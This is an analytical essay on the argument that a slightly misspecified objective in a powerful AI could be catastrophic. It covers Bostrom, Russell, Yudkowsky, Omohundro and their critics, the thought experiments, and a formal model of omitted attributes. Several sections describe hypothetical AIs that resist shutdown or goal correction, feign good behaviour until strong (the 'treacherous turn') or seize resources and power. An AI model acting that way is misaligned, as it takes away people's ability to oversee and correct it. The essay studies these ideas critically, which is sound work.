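# Could a small error in an AI system's objective be catastrophic? The argument from Bostrom and Russell, and its critics

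## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that a highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause a catastrophe because of a small error in its objective, meaning the result that people built or trained it to bring about. The best-known versions of the argument come from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote his main works on the subject at the University of Oxford; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They describe a system that causes harm without malice or malfunction, because it very effectively pursues something that is not quite what people wanted.

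The mathematician Norbert Wiener published an early form of the worry that an error in a machine's objective could be catastrophic in 1960, when the most impressive learning programs played draughts. Later authors added reasons to think that a system with the wrong objective would resist correction. They differ on how small an error would be enough to cause a catastrophe and on what counts as one.

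### Objectives, errors and optimisation

A program that chooses which posts to show on a social network might have the number of clicks as its objective. Researchers often write an objective as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Russell explains in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that "value" in this technical sense is roughly a synonym for utility and covers the desirability of anything, trivial or grand. A system pursues an objective when it picks the actions it predicts will score highest, whether or not it has feelings or wishes.

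Misspecification is any difference between U, the function a system maximises, and V, the function that scores outcomes as the people responsible for the system would. An algorithm that selects posts to maximise clicks, for example, uses clicks as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as whether users find the posts worth reading. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, says this has already gone wrong because the algorithms learned to raise the click rate by manipulating what users prefer. He gives no data there for this harm.

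Optimisation pressure is how widely a system searches possible outcomes and how strongly it brings about those that rank highest under its objective. A program that can only reorder today's posts exerts little, while one that could write its own posts, forecast each reader's reaction and act outside the network would exert a great deal. U and V may match on every outcome the weak program can reach but differ greatly on those only the strong one can reach, so the same error can be harmless in one system and serious in another.

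The far end of this scale is superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined it as an intellect far better than the most gifted people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. This definition excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing. It also excluded corporations and the scientific community, which Bostrom thought were too loosely integrated to count as intellects.

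### The argument in five premises

The authors arrange the material differently, but most versions contain these steps:

1. Highly capable AI systems will pursue objectives.
2. Those objectives will differ at least slightly from what people want.
3. Strong optimisation of a slightly different objective gives results of little worth to people.
4. The capability of AI systems may grow faster than people can find and correct the error.
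5. A highly capable system will have the means and the incentive to resist correction.

So the outcome may be catastrophic.

The first three premises describe a bad result if nobody intervenes, and the other two explain why nobody would intervene successfully. Either speed or resistance alone can prevent a successful intervention, because the machine may finish before anyone notices the fault, or may block the repair even if it is slow.

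Most of the dispute is about the word "slightly". The distinctive claim is that a powerful system with a nearly right objective would be dangerous; few people doubt this of a badly wrong one. If any difference from what people care about counts as an error, the second premise is almost impossible to deny, since nobody has ever written down everything that people care about. But then the third premise has to hold for even trivial differences, which is hard to defend. The third premise becomes plausible if only certain serious differences count, but proponents would then have to show that developers will make those errors.

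The conclusion also contains a "may". Nothing in the five steps supplies a probability.

### From Wiener to Omohundro

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) was replying to the common reassurance that a machine produces only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed them. He allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but said this could happen long after the machine had finished its task.

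Wiener based his argument on feedback. To stop a machine, an operator needs information about what it is doing as well as a switch. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the brain receives no signals about the position of the limbs. If a machine acts too fast and irrevocably for people to interfere, Wiener argued, they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

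Wiener's argument did not depend on superintelligence, because he thought a machine could outrun its operators through speed alone. He came closer to the idea that machines might resist control when he compared them to slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave a reason to expect capability to grow quickly. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was docile enough to tell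 them how to keep it under control. Later warnings share Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and his worry about control, but Good was in favour of building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

The premise about resistance comes mainly from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) set out to refute the belief that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems will show "drives", tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using those resources efficiently. The conference version (Omohundro, 2008) begins with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist attempts to turn it off. The robot's objective contains nothing sinister,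 but it covers only chess and leaves out everyone else's safety.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky asked what an optimised future would be worth. In a 2008 paper that Bostrom later quoted, he warned against reading human motives into other minds. His example was the pulp magazine cover on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as if her attractiveness to human readers were a fact about her that any creature would respond to. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) applied the same idea to the whole future. The human dislike of repetition, for instance, comes from a particular evolutionary history. Yudkowsky expected most possible utility maximisers to explore only as much as was efficient and then keep repeating the best thing they had found. He used the phrase "fragility of value" for the view that there are some human values whose loss, even one at a time, would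 leave the future without worth. The essay states this view more than it defends it. Yudkowsky wrote that the full case rested on about three quarters of his earlier blog posts.

Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its two standard definitions in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it gets better at driving.

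Bostrom argued that his thesis holds even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a system could be superb at choosing means and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp such facts. This was his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and act on it. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce, and Bostrom himself noted that it does not imply that any particular goal is easy to install. It means that developers can't count on intelligence alone to repair a faulty objective, but it gives no estimate of how faulty objectives will be.

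The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discussed five such aims. One is self-preservation, because a system that no longer exists can do little for its goal. Three others are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, which help with nearly any project. The last, which he called goal-content integrity, bears most directly on small errors. A system whose goal is changed will stop working towards the old one, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. A system whose objective is almost right has the same reason to prevent a correction. The strength of that reason should depend on how much the correction would set back the present objective.

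Bostrom qualified his claim in ways that summaries often omit. An agent might change its own goals to make a promise credible, or because other agents care what its goals are. Unlimited expansion may not benefit an agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources or that faces rivals of similar power. A system might also cooperate with people for as long as cooperation served its goal. Bostrom worried about what would happen when it no longer did.

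His 2014 book *Superintelligence* added to the two theses the claim that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. John Danaher, a philosopher who summarised the book for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives the remaining step, which is that people are made of, or rely on, resources that such a system could use for its own ends. Bostrom considered the objection that careful programming would prevent this. Danaher reports his reply that even a minor error could turn "malignant" in such a powerful system. Testing might not expose the error, because a system that was still weak could behave well to avoid correction until it was strong enough to resist. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. Danaher thinks the assumptions behind it commit one to beliefs that are hard to accept.

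### Russell's criticism of the standard model

Russell blames the way engineers build AI rather than particular objectives. In what he calls the "standard model", people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way of achieving it. Russell argues that people cannot specify an objective completely and correctly, and that they cannot foresee or prevent the harm a superhuman machine would do on a global scale while pursuing an incorrect one. Within the standard model, a more capable machine makes matters worse because it pursues the same incorrect objective more effectively. It might predict that its plan will cause problems for people, but the prediction has no effect on its choice of plan if the objective does not count those problems.

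Russell rejects the off switch as a remedy for similar reasons. A superintelligent machine would foresee that someone might switch it off and would try to prevent this, even without an instinct for survival, because it cannot achieve its objective while it is off. He concludes that AI researchers must replace the fixed objective, and he favours machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

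Five years earlier he had given the worry a more mathematical form. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them, with k smaller than n. Such a system will often set the other variables to extreme values, because the objective doesn't penalise this and it may bring a small gain in a variable that counts. If people care about an ignored variable, the result "may be highly undesirable". Russell did not claim that every omission ends this way.

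### Four ways to be slightly wrong

An objective can be slightly wrong in several ways, and an argument about one kind of error does not necessarily apply to another.

The objective may leave something out, as in Russell's example of the ignored variables and all of the main examples in *Value is Fragile*. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which then replays a single experience forever. Other minds in the essay lack the idea that feelings of discovery or friendship should correspond to real discoveries and real friends, or place no value on conscious experience.

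The objective may include everything people care about but give those things the wrong relative weights. By 2013, Yudkowsky's boredom example had become a case of this error. In a passage that Danaher quotes, an alien species shares nearly all human values but is much less prone to boredom, so it devotes most of its computing power to near-copies of one peak experience. Giving novelty a low weight is different from leaving it out of the objective, and showing that both errors lead to the same outcome requires a separate argument.

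An AI system might have a concept, such as happiness, that fits every ordinary example but differs from the human concept in circumstances nobody has met. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series on "otherness and control", quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on the same pattern among people. Alexander observes that stealing from the poor is bad and giving to charity is good under rival moral systems, because people fitted all of them to the same everyday cases, but that the systems conflict when someone follows them to extremes.

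Finally, the objective may be right for almost all outcomes and very wrong for a few. Suppose U matches V exactly on 999,999 outcomes out of a million but gives the remaining one, which is terrible, the highest score. The average error could be tiny, and a test on a thousand random outcomes would almost certainly miss the terrible one. But a system that searches all million outcomes for the highest score will choose it.

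Whether an error is small also depends on how we measure it. The forum post *On the fragility of values* points out that values can be robust once they are fully specified as a utility function, but fragile while they are still being defined. Suppose that U is now the correct function and a programmer adds a stray term W, which always lies between 0 and 1. A system that maximises U + W can gain at most one unit from W, so it will never accept an outcome more than one unit worse, by U, than the best available. If one unit is trivial on the scale of U, so is the error. Deleting a single term from the definition of U is a small change to the text, but the damage has no such limit.

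### Three senses of catastrophe

The worst outcome in these writings can be human extinction, the permanent loss of human control, or the loss of most of the value the future could have held. Bostrom describes a superintelligence that calculates digits of pi and would destroy humanity if it expected to get more digits that way. Russell writes of catastrophe for the human race, but he asks sceptics why superintelligent systems would necessarily remain under human control. *Value is Fragile* is about lost value. In it, Yudkowsky counts a galaxy full of beings quite unlike humans as a success if that future grows out of human values.

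One of these outcomes can happen without the others. Bostrom described a "false utopia", in which everyone could be alive and which people today might judge desirable, but which has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Humanity could also lose control without losing the value of the future. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on a hypothetical "Sovereign", a system that would be safe to leave in charge without human input because its goals exactly match what people would want after ideal reflection. So an argument that strong optimisation wastes most of what the future could contain does not show that anyone dies. To show extinction, it also needs the claim that the system would take the matter and energy that people live on, or would treat people as a threat.

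### How strong is the claim?

The error said to cause catastrophe gets smaller in later versions of the argument. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" and creates a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. In Danaher's account of Bostrom's 2014 book, a minor error is enough. Russell describes objectives that are incomplete or incorrect, but doesn't say by how much.

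Yudkowsky's best-known statement is more qualified than its reputation suggests. He held that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would leave the future worthless, but he immediately added, "Not every single blow will shatter all value". His claim therefore allows for many harmless errors. Carlsmith observes that readers can easily take away a broader lesson, that extreme optimisation for any slightly wrong utility function tends to lead to a worthless or horrible outcome. He cites the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that the essay's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different.

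Yudkowsky has encouraged the broader reading. In the 2013 passage he wrote that a goal system that is 90% right does not deliver 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not reach someone 90% similar to him. Elsewhere, in a remark that Carlsmith quotes, he supposed an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and claimed that the value falls off rapidly as someone mutates it. The phone number illustrates what a fragile system is like, but it gives no reason to think that values behave the same way, with every digit mattering equally and a near miss being worth nothing.

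The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. A slightly wrong objective may be correlated with the right one across the familiar outcomes on which people compared them. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger space of outcomes, and if the correlation breaks down there, a top score on the wrong objective carries no information about the right one. Carlsmith does not regard this argument as airtight. Its defenders would still have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down.

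## What do the thought experiments show?

Most people meet this argument through stories about wishes and machines rather than through Goodhart's law. A thought experiment can show that an outcome is possible and how an objective would lead to it, but not how likely it is. A story supports the claim about small errors only if it contains a small error and the harm depends on that error. Several of the famous stories contain large errors, and in some of them the harm hardly depends on the error.

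### King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice

In the Greek myth, King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and discovers too late that this includes his food. Russell groups him with the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice, because in each story "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He uses the stories to illustrate what can happen to variables that an objective leaves out. Later researchers turned this point into theorems.

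As an objective, Midas's wish ranks outcomes badly, because it gives weight to gold and none to eating, drinking or touching other people. The mistake looks small because a few extra words would have repaired the wish. Most of these stories also combine a badly wrong objective with nearly right wording, which is one reason they seem to be about slight errors.

Wiener's 1960 paper uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. A boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is out, and the broom is about to drown him when the master returns. Wiener observed that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. The error is small, because the boy wants water and leaves out only the instruction to stop, and the broom is not very powerful. The boy is in danger because he cannot stop it in time, so the story mainly supports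 the premise that a fault can cause harm before people correct it.

Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory's objective is much like that of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, but the factory has so little power that the worst result is a bankrupt owner and a warehouse full of unsold bottles.

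In both old stories, someone can undo the mistake. The apprentice's master comes home, and in Ovid's version of the other myth, the god Bacchus lets Midas wash his gift away in a river. Modern versions have no rescuer. Wiener was already moving in this direction in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he compared an "inexorable machine" to "inexorable magic" because both require people to ask the right questions in advance without fully understanding the process that will answer them.

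### Paperclips, smiles and computing hardware

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser first appeared in his 2003 paper. In the version in *Superintelligence*, an AI system that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, including its people, into paperclips, and then does the same to more and more of the observable universe.

This error is enormous, because the factory's owners wanted some paperclips as a means to other things, and the objective includes none of them. The story also assumes extreme optimisation pressure, since the system can defeat all human opposition and rebuild planets. If it had the same objective but only a factory's powers, it would be like the bottle plant in Wiener's example.

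The paperclip maximiser is better evidence for the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Yudkowsky uses it to argue for the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Suppose a system can predict how many paperclips would result from each available action. If someone makes it always take the action with the highest number, they have built a paperclip maximiser. Better predictions make it more capable. The argument works equally well for any goal, so it doesn't matter that paperclips are so far from what people want.

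Bostrom's "make us smile" example is closer to an ordinary design mistake. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for when a system satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats its purpose. In the example, a superintelligence told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

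Smiles are a fairly good proxy for happiness in everyday life. A comedian with the same objective would do no harm, since almost everything a comedian can do to make people smile also pleases them. The proxy fails when a system can produce smiles without pleasing people. The harm therefore requires both the error in the objective and the power to operate on people against their will, though that is much less power than rebuilding the Earth would take.

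In another of Bostrom's cases, the system's only goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. It turns the Solar System, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware to work on the problem. The damage comes from the means, which Bostrom called "infrastructure profusion", rather than from the answer itself. The objective includes one thing that people want and leaves out everything else, so the error is again very large. The story supports the claim that many different goals give a system reason to acquire resources.

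Bostrom also considered a more modest goal, such as making at least one million paperclips. He argued that this might not help, because a sensible agent is never completely certain that it has succeeded. It could have miscounted, and if nothing else matters to it, it may keep building equipment to check.

### The outcome pump

The most detailed story is in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you cannot reach her because you use a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that contains a tiny time machine. It resets time with a probability that depends on what happens, so outcomes with a low reset probability become more likely. The pump does not understand English, so you select your mother's body with its scanner and set the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building.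 The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her broken body into the air.

Yudkowsky then tries the obvious repairs. You forbid explosions, and your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each new rule blocks one bad outcome but leaves others possible, such as a nuclear explosion or flinging her out of the Solar System. To block them all, you would have to write down your judgement of every possible course of events. The pump also has a Regret Button, which is meant to rule out outcomes that upset you by making a reset almost certain if you press it. But a burning beam crushes you as you reach for the button, and the outcome counts as one without regret because you died before pressing it.

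Yudkowsky makes clear that the error is large. You wanted your mother to go on living, but you wished for her to be further from the middle of the building. The error looks small because a human rescuer would treat the two requests as the same.

The story is more useful for understanding optimisation pressure, because Yudkowsky explains how the pump works. If an outcome normally has probability p and the pump resets it with probability r, its new weight is p × (1 − r). In his example, a fair coin with a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails has odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

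Whether the pump makes rescue or an explosion more likely depends on its settings. Suppose that without the pump, there is a 1 in 10 chance that firefighters will carry your mother 20 metres from the centre of the building, and a 1 in 10 million chance that an explosion will throw her 100 metres. Rescue is then a million times more likely than the explosion. If the pump makes the outcome at 100 metres only twice as likely to escape a reset as the one at 20 metres, rescue is still 500,000 times more likely, and the main danger from the pump is something commonplace, such as a fall from a window. But if the outcome at 100 metres is 100 million times more likely to escape a reset, the explosion becomes 100 times more likely than rescue.

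The objective is equally wrong in both cases, and the pump favours greater distance in both. Yudkowsky does not say how steeply the reset probability falls, but the explosion requires a very steep fall. So the story supports the claim that strong optimisation can make a faulty objective deadly, but it also suggests that the same objective may do little damage when optimisation is weak.

### A future without boredom and a wrong number

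Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, which replays a single experience forever, is the best candidate for a small error because it has almost every other human value. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes another version, in which aliens with no taste for novelty devote their whole civilisation to playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever discovered.

Yudkowsky argues that the need to explore would not give an intelligent system the human kind of boredom, because exploring is useful to such a system only while it expects to find something better. People want a steady supply of new things for its own sake, even when new discoveries are no longer useful.

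Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would most damage the future, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of its expected value. His main examples in *Value is Fragile* include the loss of two of the three, so he chose errors that he expected to be unusually destructive. These examples show that leaving out certain single values might waste the future, but they don't show what a random small error would do.

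The story assumes a system that controls the whole future and optimises it to the limit. A less powerful creature without boredom would only make its own pastimes monotonous. The catastrophe is the loss of most of what the future could have contained, even if nobody dies and the experience is wonderful.

Yudkowsky's telephone number with one wrong digit is an analogy rather than a story. The error is small, and there is no optimisation pressure. The call fails because telephone companies assign numbers without regard to whether similar people have similar numbers. A letter with one misspelled word in its address, however, will usually arrive. To use the analogy, we must already know whether human values are more like telephone numbers or addresses.

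### The robot that fetches coffee

Russell illustrates his argument about off switches with a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. The robot has a reason to disable its off switch because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The robot's objective leaves out nearly everything people care about, but even a robot with a perfect objective would have a reason to avoid shutdown if it expected to do more good by staying on. The error in the objective makes this resistance harmful, because the robot prevents people from correcting the error. Moderate optimisation pressure is enough, provided the robot can foresee the shutdown and prevent it, which a real coffee machine cannot do.

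### The stories compared

| Story | Claim it supports | Size of the error | Optimisation pressure | Where the harm comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas | Getting what you asked for can destroy what you left out | Small in wording, large in content | No search, but unlimited effect on whatever he touches | The error |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Damage can come before correction | Small: no instruction to stop | Low | The lack of any way to stop it |
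| Paperclip maximiser | Great intelligence can serve a worthless goal | Very large | Extreme | Mostly the system's power |
| "Make us smile" | A good proxy can fail when new methods become available | Moderate: a proxy for happiness | High | Both error and power |
| Solar System as computing hardware | Many goals call for more resources | Very large | Extreme | Mostly the system's power |
| Outcome pump | Strong optimisation exposes gaps in an objective | Large: distance in place of survival | High, but adjustable | Both error and power |
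| Future without boredom | Losing one value can waste the future | One value, but a major one | Extreme | The error, once the system is in control |
| Misdialled number | A near miss can be worth nothing | One digit in ten | None | The way the numbers work |
| Coffee robot | A system has reason to resist shutdown | Large, but not the source of the incentive | Moderate | The ability to prevent shutdown |

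### A fairer test

Carlsmith objects to treating paperclips as the standard picture of a faulty objective. He worries about the same dangers as Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but he points out that human values and paperclips differ greatly. Even a mild effort to promote either one produces very little of the other. Someone who always imagines this case will come to expect any difference in values to be disastrous.

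Carlsmith suggests instead imagining an AI system that tries to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", qualities that developers try to train into AI assistants, but has slightly odd concepts of them. He finds it much less clear how much optimisation would make this system behave very differently from one with the right concepts, and in which situations.

Suppose such a system counts hurt feelings as a slightly more serious harm than people do. When someone asks it to review a business plan, it will be a little too kind. If it could redesign society to minimise harm as it understands it, it might make sure that nobody ever heard bad news, or its nearly correct concept of honesty might stop it. The objective in the paperclip story includes nothing that counts against the terrible plan, whereas a system with many nearly correct values has other values that could block such a plan. Whether they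 would depends on details that the example does not specify.

Carlsmith's other examples are pairs of similar moral theories. One pair is total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which aims for the highest average. The two theories rank policies in the same order as long as the population stays the same, but they can disagree when a policy changes the number of people. For example, a world of 100 billion people with wellbeing of 1 each has a higher total than a world of 10 billion people with wellbeing of 8 each (100 billion against 80 billion), but a far lower average.

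So the defenders are right that a difference with no effect in familiar cases can matter a great deal when the range of options is wider. The example also shows that the resulting loss need not be total. By the average theory, the second world is much worse than the first, but its inhabitants still have positive wellbeing, whereas a universe of paperclips has no inhabitants. Carlsmith thinks that similar values lead to different outcomes only when conditions are extreme to some degree, and he leaves open how extreme they must be for each kind of difference.

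### What the paperclip image brings with it

Carlsmith also lists features of the paperclip maximiser that readers may take for granted in any misaligned system. It has a single goal, whereas an AI system might value many things in complicated ways, as people do. It gives equal weight to all times, however distant. Its objective is linear in resources, so the billionth tonne of steel is worth as much to it as the first. And because it makes the same object over and over, the future it would create looks dull as well as alien.

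He does not claim that removing these features would make a system safe. A system with many values might have none that people share, or might gain more by pursuing the ones they don't. A future of endlessly varied static would be worthless even though it never repeated itself. He also thinks that nearly any story of AI catastrophe needs a system that cares to some extent about future outcomes. But the paperclip maximiser has this feature in its most extreme form.

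Linearity affects what a system would risk. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of the value available to it from a small amount of resources and would need whole galaxies for the last 1%. Suppose also that an attempt to seize power brings everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the system already has its 99%, the attempt is worth making only when its chance of success is above 99%. A paperclip maximiser that controls one factory has almost none of the value available to it, so it would make the attempt even with a very small chance of success.

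This also bears on Bostrom's argument about the million paperclips. His system always has some reason to keep checking, but once it is nearly certain that it has made them, that reason is so weak that a modest risk could outweigh it. The defenders can answer that a superintelligence might face no serious risk. If it could take over easily and safely, the last 1% would be reason enough. The story would then depend even more on the system's power and even less on its exact objective.

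### A mechanism rather than a forecast

Defenders reply that the stories illustrate a mechanism in which a search for the highest score finds plans that people would never consider and sacrifices whatever the score leaves out. The stories were never predictions, and nobody expects engineers to build a paperclip maximiser or to ask a superintelligence for smiles. One example is enough to show that such a mechanism is possible, and a simple one makes it easier to see.

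Yudkowsky took this position in a note he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024. He objected to readers who took the essay as a claim that a superintelligence could not understand human values, which is a separate question. He pointed out that the outcome pump is not an AI system. The essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people want. He thinks this amount is finite but not small, and it matters because developers would have to give an AI system those goals, even if it already understood them.

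Other writers have used the pump more literally. *Value is complex and fragile*, an introduction for general readers, recommends imagining advanced AI as an Outcome Pump rather than as a "super-butler". This is a claim about what AI systems will be like, and the story cannot support it. The pump has no common sense because Yudkowsky designed it that way, whereas whether a trained AI system would lack common sense depends on its training.

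Another criticism is that the stories are old. The psychologist Steven Pinker lists the sorcerer's apprentice with Frankenstein, grey goo and the Y2K bug among the imagined disasters that have always worried people. This is a good reason not to treat the stories' appeal as evidence, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is impossible, and the outcome pump arithmetic doesn't depend on that appeal.

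The reply about mechanisms is a good answer to the complaint that the stories are unrealistic. It does less to defend the claim about small errors, because the mechanism could be real and still need a large error to cause a catastrophe. In the stories of Midas, the paperclip maximiser, the Solar System turned into hardware and the outcome pump, the objective leaves out nearly everything important. "Make us smile" comes closer to a small error because smiling seems a reasonable proxy for happiness, but it is only a small part of what people want from happiness. The sorcerer's apprentice does involve a small error, but the danger is that a boy will drown, which is far short of a global catastrophe.

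Only the future without boredom combines a small error with an enormous loss, and even then some people would not consider the loss total. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a future of repeated bliss, or with one in which people have wonderful experiences that correspond to nothing real. He notes that their values would be ruinous by Yudkowsky's standards, although they are ordinary people.

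*In Praise of Boredom* also contains a version with a smaller error. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who get bored, but who count a video game level as new whenever the colours of its pixels change slightly. Their civilisation would look almost as repetitive to us as one with no boredom at all. Aliens who got bored more easily than we do would have a civilisation that seemed chaotic and lower in quality to us. If an alien species' boredom was similar enough to ours, Yudkowsky thought that each species might find the other's civilisation worth visiting. In his example, then, the loss can be nearly total, partial or very small, depending on the error's direction and size.

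## What happens when an objective leaves out something people care about?

The objectives in most of the famous stories leave out nearly everything that matters. A careful designer would be more likely to miss one or two things, and several researchers have tried to work out how much value such an omission would lose, by the standards of the people concerned. Their results are not specifically about extinction or loss of control.

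Russell claimed, without proof, that a system will often set the variables its objective ignores to extreme values. This isn't obviously true. If an objective ignores a variable, changing that variable alone doesn't affect how well the system scores, so we might expect the system to leave it unchanged.

### Why ignored variables move

The usual explanation is that the variables compete for the same resources. Suppose an AI system manages a farm and its objective is the weight of beans harvested. The farmer also likes the hedgerows, but the objective doesn't include them. Each metre of hedge takes up land that could grow beans, so removing it raises the score slightly. This is true of every metre, so a system that keeps looking for improvements will eventually remove all the hedges. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah links Russell's remark to Omohundro's argument about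 resources in the same way. He says the system takes whatever resources support the thing left out of the objective and uses them elsewhere.

On this explanation, some omissions are harmless. The colour of the barn door has no effect on the harvest, so the system has no reason to change it. If the bees that pollinate the beans live in the hedges, the system will keep some of the hedges. But it will keep them only while it has no better way to pollinate the beans, and a more capable system could find one.

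The example may also depend on its choice of objective. The hedges disappear because the system's objective is to grow as many beans as possible. If the objective were to harvest exactly 50 tonnes, and ordinary farming produced about that much, extreme measures would seem unnecessary.

But harvests vary with the weather. Suppose the system's score is −(h − 50)², where h is the harvest in tonnes. Its average score is then −(average h − 50)² − (variance of h), where the variance measures how widely the harvest spreads around its average. Once the average is 50 tonnes, the system can improve its score only by making the harvest more predictable. That could lead it to build reservoirs and greenhouses where the hedges used to be, much as Bostrom's system keeps checking that it has made a million paperclips. But it has less to gain this way. If the variance is already 1, perfect control of the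 harvest would add only one point to the average score, and a modest penalty for building work could outweigh that gain. An objective with a fixed target is therefore safer than one that always rewards more, though it isn't safe in every case.

### A model of omission

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's remark into a mathematical model. In it, a person wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. The model has five parts:

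- The state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers. Each measures one attribute that the person cares about, such as health or leisure.
- The true utility, V(s), is the value of the state to the person. It increases whenever any attribute increases.
- The proxy utility, U, is the robot's objective. It depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and increases with each of those.
- The resource constraint is C(s) ≤ 0. The cost function C also increases with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up resources and having less of anything frees some.
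- Each attribute i has a lower bound, b_i, below which it cannot fall.

The robot changes the state gradually, without breaking the constraint, until the proxy is as high as possible. The person does not know which route it will take.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and true utility is the sum of the four. To represent users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen, they cap the sum of the squares of these four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the simulated system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens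 when the proxy consists of any other pair of attributes.

The best possible state in this example has 5 of each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. If the lower bounds are zero and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the robot ends with about 7.1 of each of these and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. The designers lose almost a third of the achievable value by leaving two attributes out of the proxy.

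### Neglected attributes fall to their minimum

Russell says that a system optimising an incomplete objective will often set the omitted variables to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in their model this always happens if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state. Every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state (Theorem 1).

To prove this, suppose that the robot has settled at a state where some omitted attribute k is still above its lower bound. Reducing k slightly would free some resources, because C increases with every attribute, and would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k. The robot could then spend those resources on a small increase in an attribute that the proxy does include. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the original state did not maximize the proxy.

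The argument depends almost entirely on two assumptions. The first is that reducing an omitted attribute always frees something useful, and the second is that the robot keeps going as long as any improvement is possible. The first assumption does not hold for the bees in the hedgerow, because removing their home makes beans harder to grow.

Theorem 1 does not show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that it might even be the best state available, if the attributes in the proxy are sufficiently more valuable than the ones it leaves out.

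### An example with two attributes

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) illustrates the model with a world that has only two valuable features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y. Resources limit the world to states where 2^x + 2^y is at most 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. Each extra unit of a feature uses twice as many resources as the one before, so a fair amount of both takes fewer resources than a lot of one.

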